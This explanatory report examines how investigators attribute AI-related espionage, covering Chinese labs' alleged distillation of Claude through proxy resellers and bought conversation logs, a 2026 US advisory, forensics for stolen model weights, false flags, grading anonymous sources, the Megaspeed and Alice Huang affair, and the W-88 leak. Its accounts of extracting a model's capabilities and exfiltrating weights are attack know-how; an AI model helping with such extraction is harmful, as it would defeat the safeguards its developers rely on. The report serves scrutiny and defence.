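Chinese users often reach American models through proxy services known as "transfer stations". According to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented such services openly selling access to Claude on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that some also keep their customers' requests and sell the logs. An AI lab that buys these logs can distil Claude without querying it.

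Suppose a transfer station with 2,000 accounts and 50,000 customers, including students, programmers and small firms, sells six months of their conversations to a lab in Shanghai. Anthropic's records would contain the station's cards and addresses and the customers' prompts, but nothing about the lab. A search for repetitive questions would not flag the prompts either, because they come from ordinary use.

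The records could also point to the wrong lab. If engineers at a company in Hangzhou used the station for their daily programming, their metadata would carry that company's name. An investigator who found the name in a pool that had supplied training data might blame the company for what a lab in Shanghai had done. In February Anthropic described one proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts that carried distillation traffic alongside unrelated customers' requests, and some accounts in the pools Alibaba used also carried traffic from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Every count in the table therefore raises the question of how Anthropic divided shared traffic between companies, which it has not explained.

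In one real case of a lab buying conversations, Anthropic says SenseTime's pipeline contained transcripts from outside data vendors, taken from people who had used Claude through intermediaries. The sellers' accounts would not have revealed SenseTime as the buyer. SenseTime probably revealed itself by using Claude to write the pipeline, and a more careful buyer would not have left that trace. Without it, an investigator needs a sales contract, a witness from the transfer station, or a copy of the data set. Tests on the finished model can suggest that its developer trained it on Claude's answers, but they can't distinguish bought answers from answers the developer collected itself.

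The claim about MiniMax is harder to assess. Anthropic says the company built a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic takes the absence of Chinese models as evidence that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations. But a transfer station has an ordinary commercial reason to sell foreign models, since its customers can buy Chinese ones without it. The ownership matters more, because if MiniMax does own the shell company, it had access to the conversations and a use for them. Anthropic doesn't say how it connected MiniMax to the shell company.

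The station that sold the log broke Anthropic's terms of service, but a lab that only bought it may never have agreed to them. Whether DeepSeek's accounts queried Claude is a separate question from whether DeepSeek trained on Claude's answers, since either could be true without the other.

### The advisory from three agencies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI officially accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US AI companies' models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation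 the core of the companies' development strategy.

The advisory lists the American models that each company queried, the skills it was after, and signals for providers to watch. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) mentions new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage and sudden changes in identifying metadata. Ordinary customers can cause both, for example by programming to a deadline or switching to a new laptop. The agencies also suggest that providers quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers. As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* observes, customers who are wrongly suspected would then receive worse answers without knowing it.

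The advisory carries three agencies' names but is not fully independent of Anthropic. It repeats that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours and that DeepSeek asked for the reasoning behind finished answers, both of which Anthropic had published in February. It also refers to industry disclosures about proxy networks. It goes beyond Anthropic's reports by naming StepFun and by describing queries to GPT, Gemini and Grok. For these the agencies presumably had other companies' records or their own intelligence, but the public can't tell which.

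According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies describe a campaign that supplied training data for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and list its targets, including Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four existed, so they can have contributed only to later updates. Of the listed models, only some of the GPT-4 variants are old enough to have helped train the original V3 and R1.

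This matters for the agencies' best-known claim, that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data obtained by distillation. The figure is for the original V3, and the list of targets supports the claim least for that model. In any case, DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run.

Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it trained the base version of V3 only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, but it covers only the base version, so it does not address the accusation about R1 or about the later stages of V3's training.

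#### Replies and interests

China rejected the advisory the next day. The foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", and its spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry, as quoted in Shepard (2026), *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*. Neither spokesperson mentioned accounts or traffic in the passages the agencies quoted. None of the six companies had replied to Bloomberg when it published. Silence so soon after an accusation means little, but it becomes more significant when detailed claims go unanswered for months.

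All the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it names and supports export controls, and its February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. The US government also had policy reasons. A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the campaign as preparation for export controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. It cites a Reuters report that the State Department had told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments.

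These interests do not make the account records false, and inventing them would be risky, because other providers and the FBI hold records of the same traffic. The interests are a better reason to be cautious about claims that the records cannot support. In February Anthropic said the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Its records show what the accounts asked and what Claude answered, but not how much the answers improved DeepSeek's models. Measuring that would require training the same model without them.

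Anthropic and the agencies both acknowledge that distillation is common, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's point that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI, the American developer of Grok, had used OpenAI's outputs in training. The advisory lists Grok among the targets. CyberScoop notes that American labs also face lawsuits from artists, authors and media companies over their training data. These facts are relevant to whether "theft" is a fair word for training on another model's answers, but not to whether Alibaba used false accounts. Anthropic's claim that some of the access came through stolen cards and API keys is also a separate matter.

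### Break-ins and stolen weights

An intruder who steals weights needs to succeed only once and takes the whole model. The investigation resembles that of any other break-in, and the usual guide is *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, then both at King's College London. They argue that attribution reduces uncertainty by degrees and cannot simply succeed or fail. They divide the work into three levels:

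- Tactical: how did the intruder get in, and with what tools?
- Operational: what was the plan of the attack, and what skills, resources and knowledge did it need?
- Strategic: who is responsible, and why did they do it?

In the previous section's example, an intruder copied a lab's best model. At the tactical level, the lab's staff find that somebody logged in with an engineer's password from a rented server in Amsterdam, read the weight files and sent them out. At the operational level, they notice that the intruder went straight to the right folder despite its uninformative name, which suggests help from an employee or an earlier, unnoticed intrusion. At the strategic level, they ask who wanted the model. A rival, a government and a thief hoping to sell it would all have done the same things up to this point, so the staff need other evidence, such as an informer, an intercepted message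 or the model's reappearance.

Evidence that firmly establishes one link between an activity and the organisation behind it may give almost no support for the next. Investigators may know that the activity came from a server in Amsterdam, for example, but whoever was using the server may have rented it through a reseller. Working hours can suggest an intruder's time zone, though intruders can choose when to work. A Chinese-language comment in a program is easy to add, so it is weak evidence of who wrote the program.

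#### False flags and shared tools

A well-known false flag in cyber attacks dates from February 2018, when malicious software disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The program's header, a block of data that records which programming tools built a file, matched one in tools used by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Analysts were known to look for such matches. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the header did not fit the code that followed it, so somebody must have copied it from a Lazarus program. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

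Criminals, security testers and spies use many of the same programs, so a familiar tool does little to identify an attacker. AI has weakened two other clues. Anthropic says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, because a lone criminal with an AI model can now run campaigns that recently took many skilled people. It also describes a Russian-speaking group whose AI agents rewrote the group's malware whenever a security product recognised it. Investigators who link attacks by their shared code will therefore find fewer matches.

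Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links that actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group working for Russia's foreign intelligence service. The phrase means only that the evidence does not contradict the conclusion. The published evidence is the operator's language, methods and choice of targets. Language and methods are easy to imitate. The targets are better evidence. The group pursued more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and spent days reverse-engineering a drone's vision system, so an impostor would have had to do much of the spying that Russia would want done.

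#### Records a lab would need

A lab can't reconstruct a theft from records it never kept. The most useful are:

- access logs for the weight files, with the account, machine and time of each reading;
- login records, including failed attempts and new devices;
- the volume of data leaving the network, by destination;
- copies of the affected computers' disks and memory, made before anybody repairs them;
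- a dated list of everyone who was allowed to read the files.

Traffic records matter because weights are large and take time to transfer. A model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each takes up one terabyte, which needs about 22 hours to leave over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Logs also have to be stored where the intruder can't alter them and kept long enough to cover the theft. If the lab first learns of the theft when a rival releases a suspicious model eight months later, ninety days of logs won't reach back far enough, and the suspects include everyone who had access during the whole period.

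#### The few known cases

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known, and the clearest were not break-ins. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama models, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Many people had legitimate copies, so the file alone could not identify the leaker, and Meta never publicly named one. Mistral said its model Miqu also leaked through someone with authorised access.

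The best-known intrusion at a leading AI lab did not reach the weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and copied employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not inform the FBI or the public, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI did not publish the evidence for this strategic attribution, and because it had not told the FBI, no investigator who could subpoena the hacker's internet provider had tested it.

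## Weighing unnamed officials and press sources

The public knows about the OpenAI intrusion because two people described it anonymously to The New York Times. Much of what the public knows about smuggled chips and suspected spies also comes from unnamed sources. Readers can't question these sources, but they can often work out how close a source was to the facts and who has had a chance to contradict the story.

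### What to ask about an anonymous claim

1. Who could know this? Only a few people can know where a Chinese company keeps its servers, such as its staff, its suppliers and a spy agency that has been watching. "A senior official" describes rank, and a senior official may have read only a summary.
2. How does the source know? Somebody who has seen a document can report its wording. Somebody "briefed on" it has heard another person's account of it.
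3. What does the source gain? People with something to gain often tell the truth, but they choose which facts to leave out.
4. Do two reports share one source?
5. What did the source withhold, and would it have let anybody check the claim?
6. Who had the chance to deny it, and what would a false denial cost them?

The fourth question, whether the sources are independent, affects the estimate most. Suppose a reader thinks a smuggling claim is 30% likely, then reads an official's account that is five times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The reader's estimate should rise to about 68%. A second, equally reliable official with separate knowledge would raise it to about 91%. If the second official had only read the first one's memo, the estimate should stay near 68%, however many newspapers carry the story.

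Denials vary just as much in value. Shareholders can sue a listed American company that lies about a material fact, so its specific denials deserve some weight. A foreign ministry would deny a true spying accusation as readily as a false one, so its denial is almost no evidence either way. A failure to respond is even weaker evidence.

### The Admiralty grades

Under the Admiralty system, an intelligence officer gives each report a letter rating the source and a number rating the information. British naval intelligence devised the system around the start of the Second World War, and NATO forces still use versions of it.

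| Letter | The source is | Number | The information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Of unknown reliability | 6 | Impossible to judge |

F means the officer can't judge the source's reliability, and 6 means the officer can't judge whether the information is true, so neither is the worst grade. A habitual liar who hands over a genuine invoice might earn E1, and a trusted agent who passes on a wild rumour might earn B5.

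The letter grade for reliability depends on the source's past record, which newspaper readers rarely know when the source is anonymous, so they have to give nearly every such source an F. The newspaper's own record is a poor substitute. A good one mostly shows that the newspaper quotes people accurately and checks who they are, and an accurately quoted official can still be wrong.

Researchers have found that officers don't use the two scales as the designers intended. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) found that nearly nine in ten ratings paired a letter with its matching number, such as A1 or B2, so the second grade added very little. In *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence* (1975), Michael Samet asked US Army officers to turn the grades into probabilities. Their answers varied widely,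 and they relied more on the number than on the letter. In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), Daniel Irwin and David Mandel proposed that analysts use numerical probabilities and revise them as new information arrives.

The top grade, 1 ("confirmed by other sources"), is also reliable only if those sources are independent. An officer with three reports of the same intercepted call could wrongly grade all of them 1.

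### Probability and confidence

American intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its present form in 2015. It ties words to ranges of probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
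| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Probability is how likely something is, while confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The analyst might also give even odds, but with low confidence, that an unfamiliar company in Johor has a Chinese owner, and an hour checking the company register could raise that to 95%. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Anthropic's "high confidence" that three Chinese labs ran the distillation campaigns it reported would have been easier to assess if Anthropic had also given a probability.

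The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate what they collected from what they concluded. These rules don't apply to an official talking to a reporter, so if the official says "likely", readers can't assume that an analyst meant 55–80%, or that an analyst was involved at all.

#### How good the analysts are

There is some evidence that intelligence analysts deserve trust when they work under rules of this kind. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit's reports with what later happened. The analysts were very good at discrimination (giving higher probabilities to events that did occur) and at calibration (matching stated probabilities to actual frequencies). Their errors were mostly underconfidence, as when events called 75%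 likely happen nine times in ten. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, and underconfidence was greater on questions that mattered more for policy.

That result doesn't transfer to anonymous briefings. Mandel and Barnes scored everything the unit had forecast, including the dull questions, while an official chooses which findings to leak. The outcomes of the unit's forecasts were public, but a claim about servers in a closed building may never be confirmed or refuted. The caution that Mandel and Barnes measured can also easily disappear as a finding passes from the analyst to the official, the reporter and the headline.

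### Two reports about DeepSeek's chips

In December 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in unspecified countries that allowed their sale. After server equipment developers had inspected them, the machines were reportedly taken apart and shipped to China.

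Few people could know both of the story's claims first-hand. Someone close to the smugglers could describe the dismantling, and someone at DeepSeek could describe the training, so the evidence for one may be much better than for the other. An investigator or intelligence official might have pieced together both, but only from other people's accounts. The story also omitted the country and month, which would have let Nvidia or a server builder look up which sites its staff had inspected and go back to them.

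*Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek* (Alleyne, 2025) reports that Nvidia called the allegations unsubstantiated and "far-fetched" but promised to look into any credible tip. "Far-fetched" is an opinion about plausibility, and "unsubstantiated" describes the evidence Nvidia had seen. Neither denies that DeepSeek had the chips, which Nvidia might not have known. The opinion looked weaker three months later, when prosecutors in the Supermicro case alleged that smugglers had set up thousands of dummy servers for inspectors. People willing to do that might also dismantle a data centre, though the indictment is no evidence that anyone did so for DeepSeek.

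Reuters went further in February 2026, quoting a senior Trump administration official who said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells and that the chips were "likely" clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy objected to export controls in general but did not address the claim.

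Reuters described this as government confirmation of DeepSeek's use of the chips, and The Information had already reported the smuggling. The official's account confirms that report only if the two have separate sources. The Information's sources may have been officials who had read the same intelligence, or the official's view may have rested partly on The Information. The location is new, which suggests the official had separate knowledge of at least that. The story also quotes two former Biden administration officials, Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, who treat the smuggling as fact. They were reacting to the news, so their comments add no evidence.

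The official may have had a motive for talking to Reuters. Washington was then arguing over whether to let Chinese companies buy H200s, and the sales were stalled over conditions on the approvals. Khan said that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled chips showed how badly Chinese firms needed the H200. An official who opposed the sales would have had a reason to want the story published. The official would not discuss what it meant for DeepSeek's own chance of buying H200s.

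Some of these claims have since met a test. An Admiralty grading of each one separately, using only what outsiders could know, might look like this:

| Claim | February 2026 | December 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Blackwell chips for its next model | F3 | F2 | DePue found a Blackwell trace in the V4 weights |
| DeepSeek would remove the technical signs | F3 | F4 | V4-Flash still had 445 untouched rows |
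| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | F3 | F3 | Nothing public; the weights carry no location |
| Smugglers dismantled inspected data centres | F3 | F3 | Prosecutors alleged a different deception in another case |

The official was probably right on the most important point but seems to have been wrong about the clean-up, unless the signs DeepSeek meant to remove were of some other kind. Readers could use this small track record to judge a named official's later claims, but they won't know whether an unnamed official in the next story is the same person.

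#### The accusation against Moonshot

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, spoke under his own name in July 2026 when he accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand. Members of Congress can ask him about the accusation, and he will be embarrassed if it is false. He also named a chip model and a country, which gave Moonshot, Nvidia and the Thai authorities something specific to check. However, knowing who made the accusation doesn't show how he knows, and he works for the same government that argues for the controls.

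Later evidence modestly supported Kratsios's claim. Four months after he made it, DePue found that Kimi K3 carried the trace of a GB200 or GB300. Somebody who knew only that Moonshot had used some kind of Blackwell and guessed between the two layouts would have been right about half the time, so the match roughly doubles the odds that Kratsios knew the chip model rather than guessed it. The match doesn't show whether Moonshot's own servers were in China.

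### Megaspeed, its former executive and Nvidia's chief executive

*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang seen as target of Chinese spy plot* (Swan, Haberman and colleagues, The New York Times, 29 October 2026) cited people familiar with classified intelligence and reported that American officials had "concluded" that a top executive at Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset who was "funnelling information to Beijing". Surveillance had shown that the executive, Alice Huang, was close to Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. The article did not establish what information she had obtained or passed on, as Business Today's *Chinese intelligence asset got close to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* pointed out.

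Nvidia responded that its chief executive's meetings with her were "not unusual or unexpected" and that customers like Megaspeed received no trade secrets. China's foreign ministry called the report groundless and a smear, according to Rediff's *Nvidia CEO's female friend was Chinese asset* (2026).

Ten days later the Times reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had overseen a classified memo on the matter that spring. The sentence quoted in Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO’s Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026) now simply called her "a Chinese spy". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Jensen Huang told employees on the same day, 8 November, that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and he resigned on 12 November.

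Attorney General Todd Blanche was asked when his department had learned that Alice Huang was a spy. He replied that the question assumed something "that I have never said and that I don't know to be true". Neither he nor the FBI director had reached a conclusion, according to Yeni Safak's *US DOJ has yet to determine whether Alice Huang is a Chinese spy*.

#### Contact, asset, spy

Much of the confusion comes from treating contacts, assets and officers as the same thing, as newspapers do when they call all of them spies. A contact is anybody who is in touch with an intelligence service. An asset cooperates with the service, knowingly or, in looser use, without understanding who is asking. An officer is an employee of the service.

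The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the most detailed account of the contacts. People with knowledge of the intelligence reports said Huang was in touch with an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, from spring 2025 until autumn 2026. They also said American agencies had evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry. Neither Huang nor Kang responded to the paper's requests for comment.

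Officials do not seem to dispute the contacts. Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, a Reuters report from late November, describes how the FBI, the CIA and Rubio agreed on the underlying facts but read them differently:

- Rubio's memo indicated that the ministry had recruited her, potentially as an asset.
- The FBI's assessment was that the intelligence did not show her to be an officer or an asset.
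- The CIA's view was that the reporting did not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or was passing it to China, though new evidence might emerge.

Contact alone proves little, and the CIA's analysis gives a reason. Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services, so the ministry might contact a Chinese executive who buys billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips whether or not it had recruited her. If every asset in her position had such contacts, and 40% of executives who were not assets had them too, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5, which would raise the probability that she is an asset from 20% to about 38%. Contact that lasted more than a year is stronger evidence than a single approach, but how much stronger depends on what they discussed, which no newspaper has reported.

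The doubts about the accusation, like the accusation itself, come from unnamed sources. Reuters got the FBI's and CIA's positions from two people who had heard briefings on the intelligence. Both agencies declined to comment, and Reuters said it could not determine the details of the reports. HeadTopics' *US Intel Unsure if Alice Huang Spied for China* relays a CNN account in which a source said CIA officials were "not yet convinced" that Huang was knowingly passing information. Some officials in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies called the spy label "over-torqued". These accounts agree, but they could all come from a few people who had seen the same files.

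#### Who wanted which version

Both sides of the White House rift over China tech had reasons to talk to reporters. Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports White House Rift Over China Tech* (2026) reports that Rubio rewrote a CIA assessment in stronger language, knowing it would leak, to end Jensen Huang's influence over President Trump. Newsroom America was summarising Newsweek, which was citing The Washington Post. It is hard for anyone else to confirm what Rubio expected, and the claim has passed through three newsrooms, so it is at best a lead.

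Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, as CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports. The board did so on 23 November, after senior officials gave assurances that his return posed no risk to national security. Those assurances concern only him and don't rule out a risk from someone close to him. His resignation and return show what the board thought wise at the time, and neither is evidence about Alice Huang.

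CBS News also reported that he had admitted an affair with the former Megaspeed executive. According to Reuters, he had acknowledged being unfaithful but had not publicly addressed the alleged relationships in detail. His admission makes Nvidia's first reply less trustworthy, and that reply is a good example of a carefully worded denial.

#### What is on the record

| Claim | Public basis | Reply or dispute |
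|---|---|---|
| US agencies have investigated Megaspeed since 2024 | A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| Some of its chips went to China | Suspicions of unnamed officials; the gap in its stock | Megaspeed denies it; no charges announced by late November |
| Alice Huang was in touch with a Ministry of State Security officer | Unnamed people who know the intelligence; general remarks by the CIA's director in December | She did not respond; officials reportedly agree on the facts |
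| The ministry had recruited her | Press accounts of Rubio's memo | The FBI reportedly disagrees; Beijing denies it |
| She passed secrets to China | Unnamed officials, in October | The CIA reportedly does not find this clearly shown |

The first row has the firmest basis because it rests on a joint statement by two named departments. The Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) said that BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, whom they called its chief executive. The statement doesn't accuse anyone of spying or give the result of the visit. It supports what the Times' sources had said in October about the existence and timing of the investigation, so those sources evidently knew about the Commerce Department's work. They could have known about an export case without access to intercepted messages.

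Megaspeed says inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no violations, according to Mint. But Malaysia's ministry was still asking in November whether chips had left the country, and the Justice Department was still running a criminal investigation. BIS then put the company on the Entity List.

Singapore issued the most useful denial. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the country was worried about Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang and was investigating her alleged intelligence links. According to Khaleej Times, the home affairs ministry replied that neither the government nor its officials had said so and that "there were no such investigations", but that its investigation of Megaspeed was continuing. Because the ministry confirmed one investigation, its denial of the other is more believable than a blanket denial would have been.

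The dates also limit how much the spying claim could explain about the chips. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June. The reported contacts began that spring, so they overlapped with Nvidia's direct sales for a few months at most. According to trade records cited by the Times, though, a sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment with Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. Bloomberg had earlier put Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion or more. The two figures probably come from much the same customs data, so any error in that data would affect both.

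The Times' sources say the intelligence includes shipping records that show her and Kang's role in the network of companies. Customs officers and freight companies could check those records, which makes them more useful than the contacts for finding out who moved the chips.

The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had said only that it was unclear whether Alice Huang was an asset. On 5 December the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, spoke publicly about the case for the first time. Barnes and Haberman report in *CIA chief broadly confirms Alice Huang’s ties to Chinese intelligence* that he said his agency had tracked the contacts. Asked directly about her work with the ministry, he answered that any Chinese national must by law share information with the intelligence services. Barnes and Haberman thought his meaning was clear. His answer supports the claim of contact, but the legal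 duty he cited applies to every Chinese citizen, so it can't show that the ministry recruited Huang.

### Seventeen sources in 2018

A story can remain unproven even when many anonymous sources support it. In October 2018, Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny spy chips to be added to Supermicro's server boards during manufacture. They wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. They also wrote that 17 unnamed people, among them national security officials and company insiders, had confirmed the tampering "and other elements of the attacks".

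That phrase leaves open how many of the 17 sources confirmed that the chips existed. Some may have known only that the FBI was asking questions, or that Apple had dropped Supermicro as a supplier. Several could have heard the same briefing.

The denials were unusually specific. Apple said it had investigated and never found malicious chips, and that it was under no gag order. Amazon and Supermicro also denied the story. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware specialist and one of the few named sources, said he had explained to the reporters how such an attack might work in theory and was uneasy that the published account resembled his explanation so closely. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware.

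The best evidence against the story is that no altered board has turned up. Suppose the 17 sources had persuaded a reader that the story was 80% likely to be true. If altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, there might be a 90% chance that somebody would have shown one publicly by now. Their absence is ten times as probable if the story is false, so the reader's estimate falls to about 29%. It would fall much less for a reader who thinks that companies and governments could have kept every board secret.

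In November 2026, Bloomberg's report on the Blackwell rack in Shanghai cited a lender's filing with a serial number in it, which readers could check without trusting anyone's word. Bloomberg's 2018 story about Supermicro included nothing readers could check in this way. Bloomberg stood by that story and published another in February 2021, drawing on more than 50 interviews, but Supermicro rejected both.

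## Authenticating leaked and obtained documents

A reporter can compare a document with other records and look for a forger's mistakes, but nobody can cross-examine an anonymous official. Suppose somebody emails the news site in the invented Hangzhou case a PDF invoice that records the reseller in Kuala Lumpur selling all 64 servers to the Chinese cloud company in September 2025 for $25.6 million. If the invoice is genuine, it fills the largest gap in the site's story, which had no evidence of who bought the servers.

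### Six tests for a file

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, contains most of the tests reporters need. It covers material that anyone can find online, such as videos of war crimes, so parts of it need adapting for leaked files. The order of the tests matters because careless handling at the start can destroy evidence that later tests depend on.

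1. How did the file get here, and who has handled it? OHCHR recommends keeping an untouched original, working only on copies, and logging everyone who handles the file. It also recommends recording a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anybody alters them. A matching hash shows that the invoice hasn't changed since the reporters received it, but not that it was genuine when it arrived.
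2. Do the metadata and format fit? Metadata are details stored with a file, such as its author and creation date. If the file dates from January 2026, somebody may have forged the invoice then, or merely scanned an old one. Many websites strip metadata, so their absence is weak evidence either way.
3. Is it consistent with itself? At $400,000 each, 64 servers do cost $25.6 million. The reporters would also check that the delivery date follows the order and that the invoice number fits the reseller's usual sequence.
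4. Does it contain details a forger could not have known? The technician's photograph had already made one serial number public, so finding that number on the invoice proves little. If the invoice also lists the other 63, and they match the Texas builder's private sales records, a forger would have needed those records or the servers themselves.
5. Do independent records agree? A bank transfer or a customs entry would help, if the reporters obtained it separately. A second file from the same sender would not.
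6. Who released it, and why now? A rival reseller might want to ruin a competitor, or an official might want the story out before a vote on export rules. Either of them might have held back pages that spoil the story.

An invoice can pass all six tests and still mislead. The two companies may have written it to deceive a bank, without any servers changing hands. The buyer may have cancelled the order a week later, and the source may have left out the cancellation. Or somebody may have planted a genuine invoice because it would lead readers to a false conclusion.

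### The W-88 document

In 1995 a Chinese official approached American diplomats, apparently in Taiwan, and offered to spy for the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* reports that his papers included one stamped "secret" with design information on the W-88, the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. It was dated 1988 and described the egg-shaped first stage that American designers had used to make the warhead smaller.

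The document passed the fourth test about as well as any document can, because its details were real and top secret. But in 1996 the CIA decided that the official was a double agent working for China's Ministry of State Security. A spy service that wants the other side to trust its agent may have to give him something true to hand over. If the ministry chose the pages, the Americans learned from them something China knew, but perhaps not everything, and not how China had learned it. Nobody has publicly explained why Beijing would reveal it.

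American officials therefore had good evidence that classified data had reached China, but almost none about how it got there. One official told the Los Angeles Times that the information "could have come from thousands of places" in the government. The government had printed it in a classified booklet kept on Navy ships and at Air Force bases.

#### How the investigation narrowed to one man

The Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, nevertheless settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, where the W-88 was designed. The Department of Justice's *The Bellows Report* (2000), a review for the Attorney General led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, found that suspicion of Lee predated the evidence. Notes apparently taken at an Energy Department meeting on 6 June 1995 mention Lee and his wife. The department had not yet formed its panel of experts,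 told the FBI or received the Chinese document.

The panel of weapons designers and intelligence analysts met four times that summer. On 8 September it set out its conclusions in nine points on two pages. Most of the wording is still secret, but the Attorney General's Review Team describes the finding in its report's executive summary as a "limited compromise" of classified data. According to *The Predicate*, the report's chapter on how the case began, the panel also thought that China might have made its advances without American secrets.

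On 31 October, after the designers had gone home, analysts from the department briefed the FBI. They said the panel believed that China had obtained much more, but this was the analysts' own view. No designer attended, and the FBI never received the nine points. The wording of the department's September letter to the FBI had not come from the panel either. In July an FBI supervisor had supported assessing whether there was at least a "high probability" that China had the design, and the letter used that language. Bellows's team thought that the FBI had in effect told the department which words would start a full investigation.

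The department finished its own inquiry in May 1996 with a report that singled out Lee as having opportunity, motive and legitimate access. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, another chapter of the Bellows report, describes the inquiry as a "funnel" that should have been a "sieve". Investigators had planned to look at Pantex, the Texas plant that had received the design information, but the final report doesn't mention it. They also did not check the department's headquarters or give the FBI a list of places outside the department that held the data. The FBI then investigated only Lee and his wife, although the report named other employees who had access and had traveled to China.

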